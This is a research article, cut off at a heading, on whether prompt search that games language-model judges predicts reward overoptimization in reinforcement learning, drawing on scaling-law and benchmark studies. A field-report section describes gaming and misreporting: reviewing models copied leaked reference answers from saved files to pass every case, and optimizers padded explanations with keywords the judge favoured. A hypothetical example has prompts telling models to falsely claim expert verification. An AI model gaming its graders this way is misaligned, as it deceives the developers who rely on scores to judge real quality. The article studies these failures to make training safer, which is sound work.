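# What gaming of language-model judges by prompt search shows about overoptimization in training

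## Language-model judges as training targets, and the inference in question

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of another model. Developers use judges where no fixed rule can settle whether an output is good, as with an essay, a piece of medical advice or the summary of a contract. Some of the mistakes judges make are systematic, such as giving higher scores to a certain tone or layout regardless of content. Anyone who can query a judge can look for such mistakes by prompt search, which means trying different instructions on the model under evaluation and keeping the one that scores best. The same judge may also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which takes more compute and adjusts a model's internal parameters (its weights) so that high-scoring outputs become more common. It is an open question how far a flaw found by prompt search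 predicts what will happen in reinforcement learning.

### How a grader arrives at a number

The reward model is the older kind of learned grader. It is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, without reasons or criteria. Its developers collect pairs of answers, have people mark the better one in each pair, and train the network until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number.

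Developers can turn a judge's text into a score in several ways. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges rate each answer with a whole number from 0 to 9, then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If a judge puts 50% on a 7, 30% on an 8 and 20% on a 6, the answer gets a score of 7.1, which can separate it from another answer that would otherwise tie with it at 7. Developers can also give the judge a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with weights. In the basic set-up that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the judge returns true or false for each criterion, and the reward is the summed weight of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and an answer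 meets only the first and last criteria, it gets 0.7. The term "learned evaluator" covers both judges and reward models, but not unit tests or exact-match rules.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model, called the policy, on rewards or preferences that another model supplies. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In one, a language model labels which of two answers is better, and a reward model then learns from the labels. In the other, the language model's scores serve directly as rewards.

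Large laboratories do train this way. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that, for tasks that are hard to verify, it stopped using conventional reward models, which need many human labels. It now uses rubric-guided data and a "generative reward model", which is a language-model judge. The policy network itself is the judge, and DeepSeek trains it in both roles together.

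### One training step and one round of search

Much of the research on training against judges uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used it to train a small model on mathematics problems with a judge as the only reward, and their runs give a concrete picture of a single step. The policy writes eight answers to each of 32 problems, and the judge grades all 256. Within each group of eight, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

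$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result is the answer's advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it scored than the other attempts at the same problem. An update to the weights then makes the wording of above-average answers slightly more likely and the wording of below-average answers slightly less likely. The next step starts from the updated model. Lyu and colleagues ran 300 steps, for a total of 76,800 graded answers.

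Grading on a curve like this means that a judge's small bias can steer an update when nothing else distinguishes the answers. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but two sound confident, and the judge gives those two a 7 and the rest a 6. The confident pair gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. If the judge's bias were only a tenth of a point, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among GRPO's trade-offs that groups with little spread in reward produce large advantages. A bias that raises all eight scores equally has no effect.

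The original algorithm also includes a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. The drift is measured by KL divergence, which gives the distance (in nats) of the policy's output distribution from the original one. Lyu and colleagues trained without this penalty, as did Liu and colleagues by default, who saw no benefit from it.

Prompt search is any procedure that proposes, scores and keeps better instructions for a model without changing its weights. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a round begins with an existing instruction and three sample tasks. The system attempts the tasks and receives a score and written feedback on each. A language model reads the instruction, the attempts and the feedback, then drafts a revised instruction. The system repeats the three tasks with the revision. If the score improves, the system adds the revision to the pool of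 candidates and evaluates it on a larger validation set.

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, ran a loop of this kind against judges of law-exam answers. They sampled four answers to each of 60 questions to find weaknesses in the current instruction, and four answers to each of another 240 questions to choose between instructions. Scores settled within six rounds.

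| | One round of prompt search | One GRPO step |
|---|---|---|
| What can change | The wording of the instruction | The policy's weights |
| Feedback | Scores, usually with written comments | One number per answer |
| Source of new behaviour | A model's written proposal | Chance variation among sampled answers |
| Graded outputs | Agrawal and colleagues: 6, plus a validation pass if the revision wins. Elganayni and colleagues: 240 for feedback, 960 to test a candidate | Lyu and colleagues: 256 |
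| Graded outputs in a whole run | Agrawal and colleagues: 1,839 to 7,051, depending on the task | Lyu and colleagues: 76,800. Agrawal and colleagues, for comparison: 24,000 |

The source of new behaviour probably matters more than the counts. A search can write "state that you have double-checked the answer" into the prompt even if the model would never produce that claim unprompted, whereas GRPO can reinforce the claim only after the policy produces it by chance. But once a quirk has appeared and earned a reward, GRPO can amplify it, even if nobody would think to write it as an instruction.

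The two procedures also differ greatly in cost. All of the basic GEPA runs on the commercial model GPT-4.1 mini, across six benchmarks, cost 86 dollars. Most of those benchmarks have checkable answers, so the figure is evidence about the cost of prompt search but not about the gaming of judges. Liu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours on 32 A100 processors. This is about 3,840 processor-hours, not counting the four additional machines that hosted the judge. A developer who could learn from a few thousand graded answers whether a judge is safe to train against would save a good deal of money and might avoid a spoiled model.

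Checking the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers takes even less compute, but it is a weak guide to how well the judge will work in training. Zhang and colleagues switched their judges from true-or-false verdicts to ratings from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, accuracy fell in all four settings they examined, yet the ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, as graded by a larger model. Prompt search at least puts the judge under some optimization pressure, as training does, though it is harder to say whether it is the right kind.

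### Proxy score, gold score and a grader that likes confidence

The proxy score is the score being optimized, in this case the judge's. The gold score is a more trusted score used to check whether quality rose. It might come from experts, a hidden answer key or a much stronger model. Overoptimization means that further optimization raises the proxy score while the gold score stalls or falls. Judge gaming means raising a judge's score by exploiting its errors, without improving the work it grades. Both are instances of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) cites the familiar cases from reward models, which give longer or more agreeable answers higher scores even when they are no better.

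In a hypothetical example, a judge grades answers to home-repair questions out of ten and scores confidently worded answers too highly. A developer runs prompt search against it. Later, a panel of plumbers and electricians grades the same answers on the same scale.

| Round | Newest addition to the instruction | Proxy score (judge) | Gold score (panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 6.0 | 5.8 |
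| 1 | "Explain each step." | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 2 | "List the tools needed." | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| 3 | "Do not hedge." | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| 4 | "Write as a leading expert and never mention doubt." | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| 5 | "State that professionals have verified the answer." | 9.3 | 5.2 |

The first two additions help, though the judge's score rises by 1.4 points and the panel's by only 1.0. From round 3 on, the developer is gaming the judge, presumably without meaning to, and answers that should tell the reader to call an electrician no longer do. The judge's score keeps rising at a steady rate after the answers start to get worse, so a developer who saw only that score would pick round 5, the worst prompt of the six.

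Real judges do respond to this sort of wording. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) told a language model to rewrite 504 conference papers in a confident and a hedged style without changing the scientific content, then gave both versions to six language-model reviewers. Every reviewer scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one, by a factor of between 1.3 and 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at the top of that range, would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found the same preference in job-interview grading, where confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610. Human graders may not share it. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), which tested older models, judges marked down answers that expressed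 uncertainty, whereas people graded answers on correctness.

The flaw that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found is mostly a penalty on hedging, which matters for predicting gaming. All six reviewers scored the hedged papers below the originals, but only two scored the confident papers significantly above them. Adding hedges to a confident paper lowered its score with all three reviewers tested, while adding emphatic words to a hedged paper did not reliably raise it. A policy that seldom hedges would therefore gain little by exploiting this flaw.

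### Why a higher judge score settles nothing

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the total effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is noise. In the home-repair example, the judge's score rises by 1.9 points between rounds 2 and 5. The panel's grades show that quality fell by 1.6, so, ignoring noise, the bias term rose by 3.5. Without the panel's grades, there is one equation with two unknowns, and the rise of 1.9 is equally consistent with a real improvement of 1.9. Grading more answers averages out the noise but does not reduce the bias. Wang and colleagues point out that real quality is usually unobservable in the open-ended tasks for which people use judges.

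Adding a second judge helps only if its faults differ from the first's. All six reviewers in the conference-paper experiment leaned the same way, so any one of them would have tended to confirm another's mistake. Strong judges can also disagree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred answers from a rubric-trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs. Those answers were more complete but badly padded, and they passed a redundancy test at most 1% of the time, against 35–42% for the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated the completeness as outweighing the length, but another strong judge, GPT-5.6-luna, did not. Researchers often have to stipulate which score counts as gold, and any finding about gaming is only as reliable as that choice. Liu and colleagues, for example, openly named one large model their "gold-standard" judge.

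### Four claims

When people draw a conclusion about training from a prompt search that gamed a judge, they may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

The existence claim is that if prompt search succeeds in gaming a judge, the judge has an exploitable flaw. This is close to true by definition, so what needs evidence is that gaming took place. A proxy score that rises on fresh questions while the gold score stays flat or falls would support that. If the gold score rises in step with the proxy score, the search found a better prompt and did not game the judge. If the proxy gain vanishes on fresh questions, it was noise or overfitting.

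Without further testing, we can infer much less about which flaw a policy will find. The same-flaw claim is that a policy trained against the judge will exploit the flaw that prompt search found. To test this fairly, researchers would name the flaw in advance, train a policy against the same judge and check whether the policy exploits that flaw. The claim fails if the policy games the judge in some other way, or not at all. Lyu and colleagues show how such a test can work. They recorded their predictions before training, based on how often the policy already produced a pattern and how often the judge accepted it. But their candidate flaws came from a fixed list of suspicious answers rather than a prompt search, so their design would need adapting.

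The severity claim is that a stronger optimizer will exploit the judge more than prompt search did. It could hold even if the same-flaw claim fails, because training might find a different flaw and do more damage with it. Testing it requires running both procedures from the same starting model against the same judge, then comparing how far the proxy score diverges from the same gold score in each. Measured overoptimization curves for reward models give some reason to expect the claim to hold. But it assumes that reinforcement learning is the stronger optimizer. On the open model Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues' prompt search reached higher scores than GRPO on five of six tasks, with less than a third of the graded attempts. Training can change more than prompt search can, but it may not raise the score further in a run of ordinary length.

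Developers would most like to rely on the all-clear claim that training against a judge is safe if prompt search finds no flaw in it. Supporting this claim would require many judges that passed a search and then went through full training runs without a drop in the gold score, and the evidence would cover only searches at least as thorough as those. One judge that passed a serious search but was then exploited in a training run would refute the claim.

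## Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning against the same reward model

The best-known evidence for the severity claim comes from reward models rather than judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared how far a weak optimizer and a strong one could optimize against the same reward models before quality fell. The weak optimizer was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Like prompt search, it leaves the weights fixed. The strong optimizer was proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO simplifies.

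### A reward model in place of people

Human graders would have been too expensive for this many measurements, so Gao and colleagues took their gold scores from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They used this gold model's comparisons of 90,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

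One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 sampling picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. Best-of-30,000 picked an answer about potholes, which scored 0.95 from the proxy and 0.55 from the gold model. The gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge, and its scores count as the true reward only because the experiment defines them that way. Averaging over many questions smooths out such jumps in the gold score.

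### Two curves and their peaks

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original policy follows from n alone. An answer that beats a share u of the policy's other answers becomes $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely to be the output, and averaging the logarithm of that factor gives

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, followed two different curves:

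$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, α sets the early rate of improvement and β sets how quickly that rate falls. Each method has its own values of α and β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it is probably wrong for very short runs.

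The peaks are where the derivatives equal zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

Beyond the peak, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance.

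Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.24 for reinforcement learning. These values are invented but reproduce the pattern in the paper. The gold score peaks at 1.00 for best-of-n, when d = 2 (4 nats), and at 1.08 for reinforcement learning, when d = 4.48 (20 nats).

| KL (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
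| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.07 |
| 100 | Out of reach | – | 0.47 |

Best-of-n is much safer in practice, although it looks more dangerous at equal KL, because nobody will draw 24 million answers to a prompt. In PPO without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d is roughly proportional to the number of steps. If the run in this example peaked after 300 steps, it would have lost everything it gained by about step 815, and a developer could easily train that long by accident.

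### Similar damage at the same proxy score

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement and the same decline. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between proxy and gold but peaked at a somewhat higher gold score.

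This complicates the severity claim. At a given proxy score, reinforcement learning did not exploit the reward model much more than best-of-n did, and its peak result was slightly better. Reinforcement learning is more dangerous because it can keep raising the proxy score after best-of-n would need too many samples to continue. Best-of-n may therefore predict the effects of training fairly well up to the highest proxy score it can reach, but it gives no information about higher scores.

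Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare different methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without affecting either score. A small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL.

Larger proxy reward models led to less overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This comparison covers only two policy sizes, both small by current standards.

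Adding a KL penalty to the reward raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping. If that holds generally, the lack of a penalty in Lyu and colleagues' judge-training runs matters less than it seems, provided the runs were not too long. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also studied only reward models; later work looked for overoptimization against judges with and without reasoning.

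### A ceiling set by KL and by data

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data as well, but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and suits a given prompt with probability p. Someone picks M pairs of answers without knowing their rewards or the prompt to come, and an annotator marks the better answer in each pair. A policy that learns from these comparisons and stays within K nats of its starting point can improve its average gold reward by at most

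$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof sets two separate limits, and the lower one applies.

The KL limit holds because the starting policy chooses answers without regard to their reward, so its rewards have a spread of at most σ. By a standard inequality, moving the policy K nats from its start can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

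The limit from data follows from counting the compared answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. At best, the policy finds the top answer among the roughly 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1+2pM)).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the data limit equals the KL limit at 6.4 nats, where the maximum gain is 3.6σ. With a tenth of the data, the two limits are equal at 4.1 nats, and the maximum gain is 2.9σ. Moving the policy further cannot raise the maximum, though the bound does not imply that the gold score will fall. Aouad and colleagues also show that the bound is tight to within a constant factor, by constructing a set of comparisons that lets a policy come that close to it.

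A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the researchers trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The line in √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variance for the larger proxies and about 95–96% with noisy labels.

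The data are less decisive about the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, plain log M explained 99.0%, statistically indistinguishable from the square root's 99.2%, and with noisy labels it did very slightly better than the square root. The square root fits better for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the sampled answers to imitate the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They did not train any policies, so their experiment supports the law for data but adds little about how training itself goes wrong.

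### Where prompt search sits on this scale

Neither of these papers tested prompt search, so what follows is analysis, not measurement.

Suppose a developer writes 50 prompts independently and keeps the one with the highest judge score. With 50 possible outcomes, the judge's scores can contribute at most log 50 ≈ 3.9 nats of information to the choice. Best-of-50 sampling has a similar KL divergence, 2.9 nats. If the prompts' average scores follow a normal distribution, the winner will beat the typical prompt by at most 2.8 standard deviations on average. That standard deviation measures the spread between prompts' average scores, which is probably much narrower than the spread between the scores of single answers. By these measures, prompt search looks like a weak optimizer.

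But the 3.9 nats measure only the selection, not how far the chosen prompt moves the model's outputs. Suppose a prompt includes the instruction "Begin by stating that two professionals have checked this answer," and the model always opens that way with the instruction but only once in a billion answers without it. That one prompt, with no selection, moves the output distribution by at least log 10⁹ ≈ 20.7 nats, about twice as far as best-of-60,000 sampling does. Best-of-n would need about a billion samples to find one such answer.

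KL divergence cannot show whether prompt search or training optimizes harder against the grader. In reinforcement learning, the reward drives the policy's systematic movement, so a large KL divergence usually means a lot of optimization against the grader. But in prompt search, most of the divergence comes from the choices of whoever wrote the prompt, who may not have been thinking of the judge's flaws.

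The figure of 3.9 nats also assumes that the developer writes all 50 prompts before seeing any scores. Agrawal et al. and Elganayni et al. instead used feedback on one prompt to shape the next, so their candidates are not independent. Even if the judge returned only "better" or "worse", 50 rounds could convey 50 × log 2 ≈ 35 nats. Written feedback can convey much more. A comment like "excellent, authoritative tone" comes close to identifying a flaw in the judge, which the next prompt can exploit. The count also leaves out what the rewriting model had learned about graders' preferences before the search began.

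A test of the severity claim should therefore compare gold scores at equal judge scores, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n and PPO, rather than at equal KL or equal compute.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

The KL part of Aouad and colleagues' argument applies to any quantity that is normally distributed over the starting policy's answers, and a judge's bias could be such a quantity. If the bias has standard deviation $\sigma_B$, moving K nats from the starting policy can raise the average bias by at most $\sigma_B\sqrt{2K}$. A short training run with a KL penalty would then limit the gaming, whichever flaw the policy exploited.

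That guarantee depends on extreme errors being very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL, while its true quality can stay the same. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the starting policy writes an odd answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 1,000 points too high. A policy that gives that answer 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 points for only 0.08 nats, so a KL penalty would do little to discourage it.

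A judge that scores from 0 to 10 cannot fail this badly, because the same 1% of answers could add at most 0.1 points to its average score. Kwa and colleagues make this point about bounded rewards in general. Ordinary gaming, in which the scores of many answers are slightly biased, is still possible.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in real reward models and found little sign of them. Rewards from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, were roughly normal over 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. The researchers also searched for token sequences that would get unusually high rewards from Starling. The best sequence was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is a reason for caution about the same-flaw claim, because a search can find a real flaw that a policy has almost no chance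 of reaching in training.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit, yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Gao and colleagues' own analysis doesn't explain the fall either, because if the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never drop. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, so the answers a reward model overrates most are often bad. They acknowledge that Gao and colleagues' reward models may instead have had errors with heavier tails. The hypothetical home-repair judge fits the first explanation, since the false claim of verification both raised the judge's score and made the answers worse.

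### Whether cheap tests predict training

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a weak guide for judges, and it is also an imperfect guide for reward models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of wrong labels. They treated each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. Accuracy correlated at 0.75 with best-of-n results and at 0.64 with PPO results, and proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

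Best-of-n results depended more on whether the proxy could tell middling answers from poor ones, while PPO results depended more on whether it could tell the best answers from middling ones. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which soon leads the policy to produce answers near the top of the quality range. A judge could be reliable over the part of that range that a light search explores but unreliable just above it.

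The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) states that a higher score on reward-model benchmarks did not necessarily mean a better model after reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, scores on the popular benchmark RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, the best of three benchmarks had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results.

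A best-of-n trial might seem a better guide, since it at least optimizes against the reward model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tried this on a large scale. Over 113 reward models, scores on their new benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. They then used 17 reward models in PPO, with a starting policy that averaged 54.1 on the test tasks. Four of the 17 show how far the two kinds of result can diverge:

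| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a different model line from the policy | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on the policy's own starting model | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same starting model, weaker | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same starting model, very poor | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The two result columns average different sets of tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. The reward model that did best in best-of-16 sampling barely changed the PPO policy's score, while one that did much worse produced a policy that scored nearly six points higher. Malik and colleagues traced the failures to a mismatch between reward model and policy, either in the model line or in the training prompts. They did not show that the policies had gamed the reward models, and a poor training signal could explain the lack of progress just as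 well. A good best-of-n result therefore did not guarantee a good policy, although a terrible one did correctly predict a terrible policy.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, got a more hopeful result from a different measurement. Instead of the quality of the selected answers, they measured how far the proxy and gold curves separate as n grows to 1,024, which is 5.9 nats. With f as the gold curve and g as the proxy curve, their degree of overoptimization is

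$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where x is the square root of the KL divergence and k is the largest distance reached. A γ of 0 means that the curves coincide. For 14 reward models used in mathematics, γ explained more than 70% of the variance in PPO results. Accuracy on RewardBench-style pairs, with a human solution against a GPT-4 one, explained at most about 3% of the variance in γ.

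Overoptimization under a weak optimizer can predict results under a strong one, at least in mathematics, where the right answer supplies the gold score. It is unclear how to reconcile this with Malik and colleagues' finding. Perhaps best-of-16, at 1.8 nats, applies too little pressure to expose the faults that matter in training. Measuring overoptimization this way also takes more than 500,000 model calls per reward model. Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that needed fewer calls and tracked γ, and found another instance of Goodhart's law. A benchmark that tracked γ closely (r² near 0.9) explained 74% of the variance in PPO results, while one that tracked it less closely explained more than 83%.

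Reward-model ensembles are the clearest case of a safeguard that worked fully in a best-of-n test but only partly in training. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using open models and, in some runs, 25% wrong labels. They trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, then scored each response by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both rules removed overoptimization in best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. In PPO, where most runs stayed below 150 nats, both rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

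Combining the ensemble of five reward models with a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped overoptimization in PPO without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and the resulting policy was noticeably worse. Taking the lowest of the five scores works as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. But models trained on the same comparisons will probably share any flaw that comes from those comparisons, and then even the lowest score will be too high.

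## Prompt rewriting against judges in contract and code review

Best-of-n sampling only roughly approximates prompt search, so records of real prompt searches against real judges deserve close attention. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a search in which a prompt edit raised a judge's pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system got no better at identifying defects. Wahi, an AI research engineer, published this field report in September 2026 after running prompt-optimization loops in production for months. The loops covered ten test suites in contract analysis, compliance review and code quality.

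### One turn of the loop

A suite is a set of cases, such as contract clauses, with reference answers. A prompt tells a language model how to review the cases, and the loop edits that prompt to raise the pass rate. After a first scoring of the suite, each iteration has five steps:

1. A critic model reads the failed cases and diagnoses what went wrong.
2. An optimizer model drafts an edit to the prompt.
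3. Ordinary code checks the draft. It rejects drafts that edit more than two instructions, add more than one example, tell the reviewing model to read files or run commands, or break the output format.
4. An auditor model grades the draft. If it objects, the optimizer can revise, for up to three attempts. The auditor cannot overrule the code checks.
5. The system scores the suite again with the new prompt and reverts the edit if the pass rate drops.

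The loop stops after three iterations without improvement. In one iteration on a 100-case suite, the critic, optimizer and auditor together used about 15,000 tokens, while re-scoring used about 45 million. Grading therefore accounts for nearly all the tokens used in this kind of search.

Over about fifty iterations, the safeguards stopped 13 changes. The auditor had approved six of these, but they lowered the pass rate, in one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. Re-scoring catches such edits because the score falls, but it would keep an edit that games the judge, since that raises the score.

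The field report has a single author, who used one family of commercial models and could not release the systems. The suites had 9 to 100 cases, most of them fewer than 20, and each pass rate comes from one run. Rerunning an unchanged suite typically changed the result by at most one case. The report covers only failures that came up during other work, so their number is weak evidence of how common judge gaming is.

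### Borrowed vocabulary

In the central case, a judge compared the reviewing model's explanation of each defect with a reference explanation and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer exploited this by changing the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose by 56.9 points, but precision, the share of flagged defects that were real, did not change.

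No earlier edit had mentioned the keywords to the optimizer. It may have picked them up from the failed cases, since the same kind of judge had rejected a correct explanation for lacking a standard phrase. In that case, the clause set a revenue target in a services agreement. The reviewing model's explanation was that the contractor could not control revenue, while the reason in the reference answer was that the document was the wrong type of contract. Both were valid reasons to flag the clause.

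The two pass rates probably cover different numbers of cases. Among suites of up to 100 cases, only one with 65 could produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, and most of the suites in this work were far smaller. The counts could differ if the judge graded explanations only where the model had flagged something. Small counts, such as 3 passes out of 13 and then 12 out of 15, would fit the percentages, and even then chance would be an unlikely explanation for the rise.

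This is good evidence for the existence claim, but the explanations the judge graded could have improved while precision stayed flat, because precision measures only whether the model flagged the right things. The content of the edit makes such an improvement unlikely, though only an expert reading of the explanations could rule it out.

It is also unclear how much harm the edit did, because the published percentages do not separate two possible effects. If many of the original failures were sound explanations in the wrong words, the new opening mostly corrected unfair rejections while adding some boilerplate. If it also got unsound explanations accepted, the flaw is more serious, because a policy trained against this judge could be rewarded for bad reasoning.

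A larger test suggests that prompt optimizers often game their criteria. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) ran two optimizers on 148 difficult instruction-following tasks and had a separate language model inspect the resulting prompts. It flagged 85.8% of the prompts from TextGrad, an established optimizer, and 37.2% of those from their own method as gaming the criteria. These rates depend on that model's judgment, and the tasks had checkable requirements such as a minimum length, so the results are only indirect evidence about the grading of open-ended work.

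### High scores with other causes

Several other failures in the field report produced misleading scores without any misjudgment by a learned evaluator. In early runs, the reviewing models could open files, and some found saved evaluation results that contained the reference answers. They copied the answers and passed every case in all six affected suites. Without file access, the pass rates were between 35.3% and 88.9%. A badly written case revealed the copying, because its reference answer treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no model would have done without copying.

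In another failure, a model rewriting a judge's prompt replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output then lacked the required fields, and the parser silently filled in a 3 for every score. These 3s were closer to the reference scores than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the broken prompt.

Inverted labels did the most direct damage. A data-conversion bug marked some non-compliant contracts as compliant, so the system counted the reviewing model's correct flags of missing tax clauses as errors. In response, the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Wahi classes this as a loss of capability and the vocabulary case as exploitation.

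All three problems could also spoil a training run, but engineers can fix them by removing the files, making the parser report its errors and correcting the labels. The problems are not evidence about a judge's own biases, so they neither support nor undermine any of the four claims.

### Rewriting the judge's rubric

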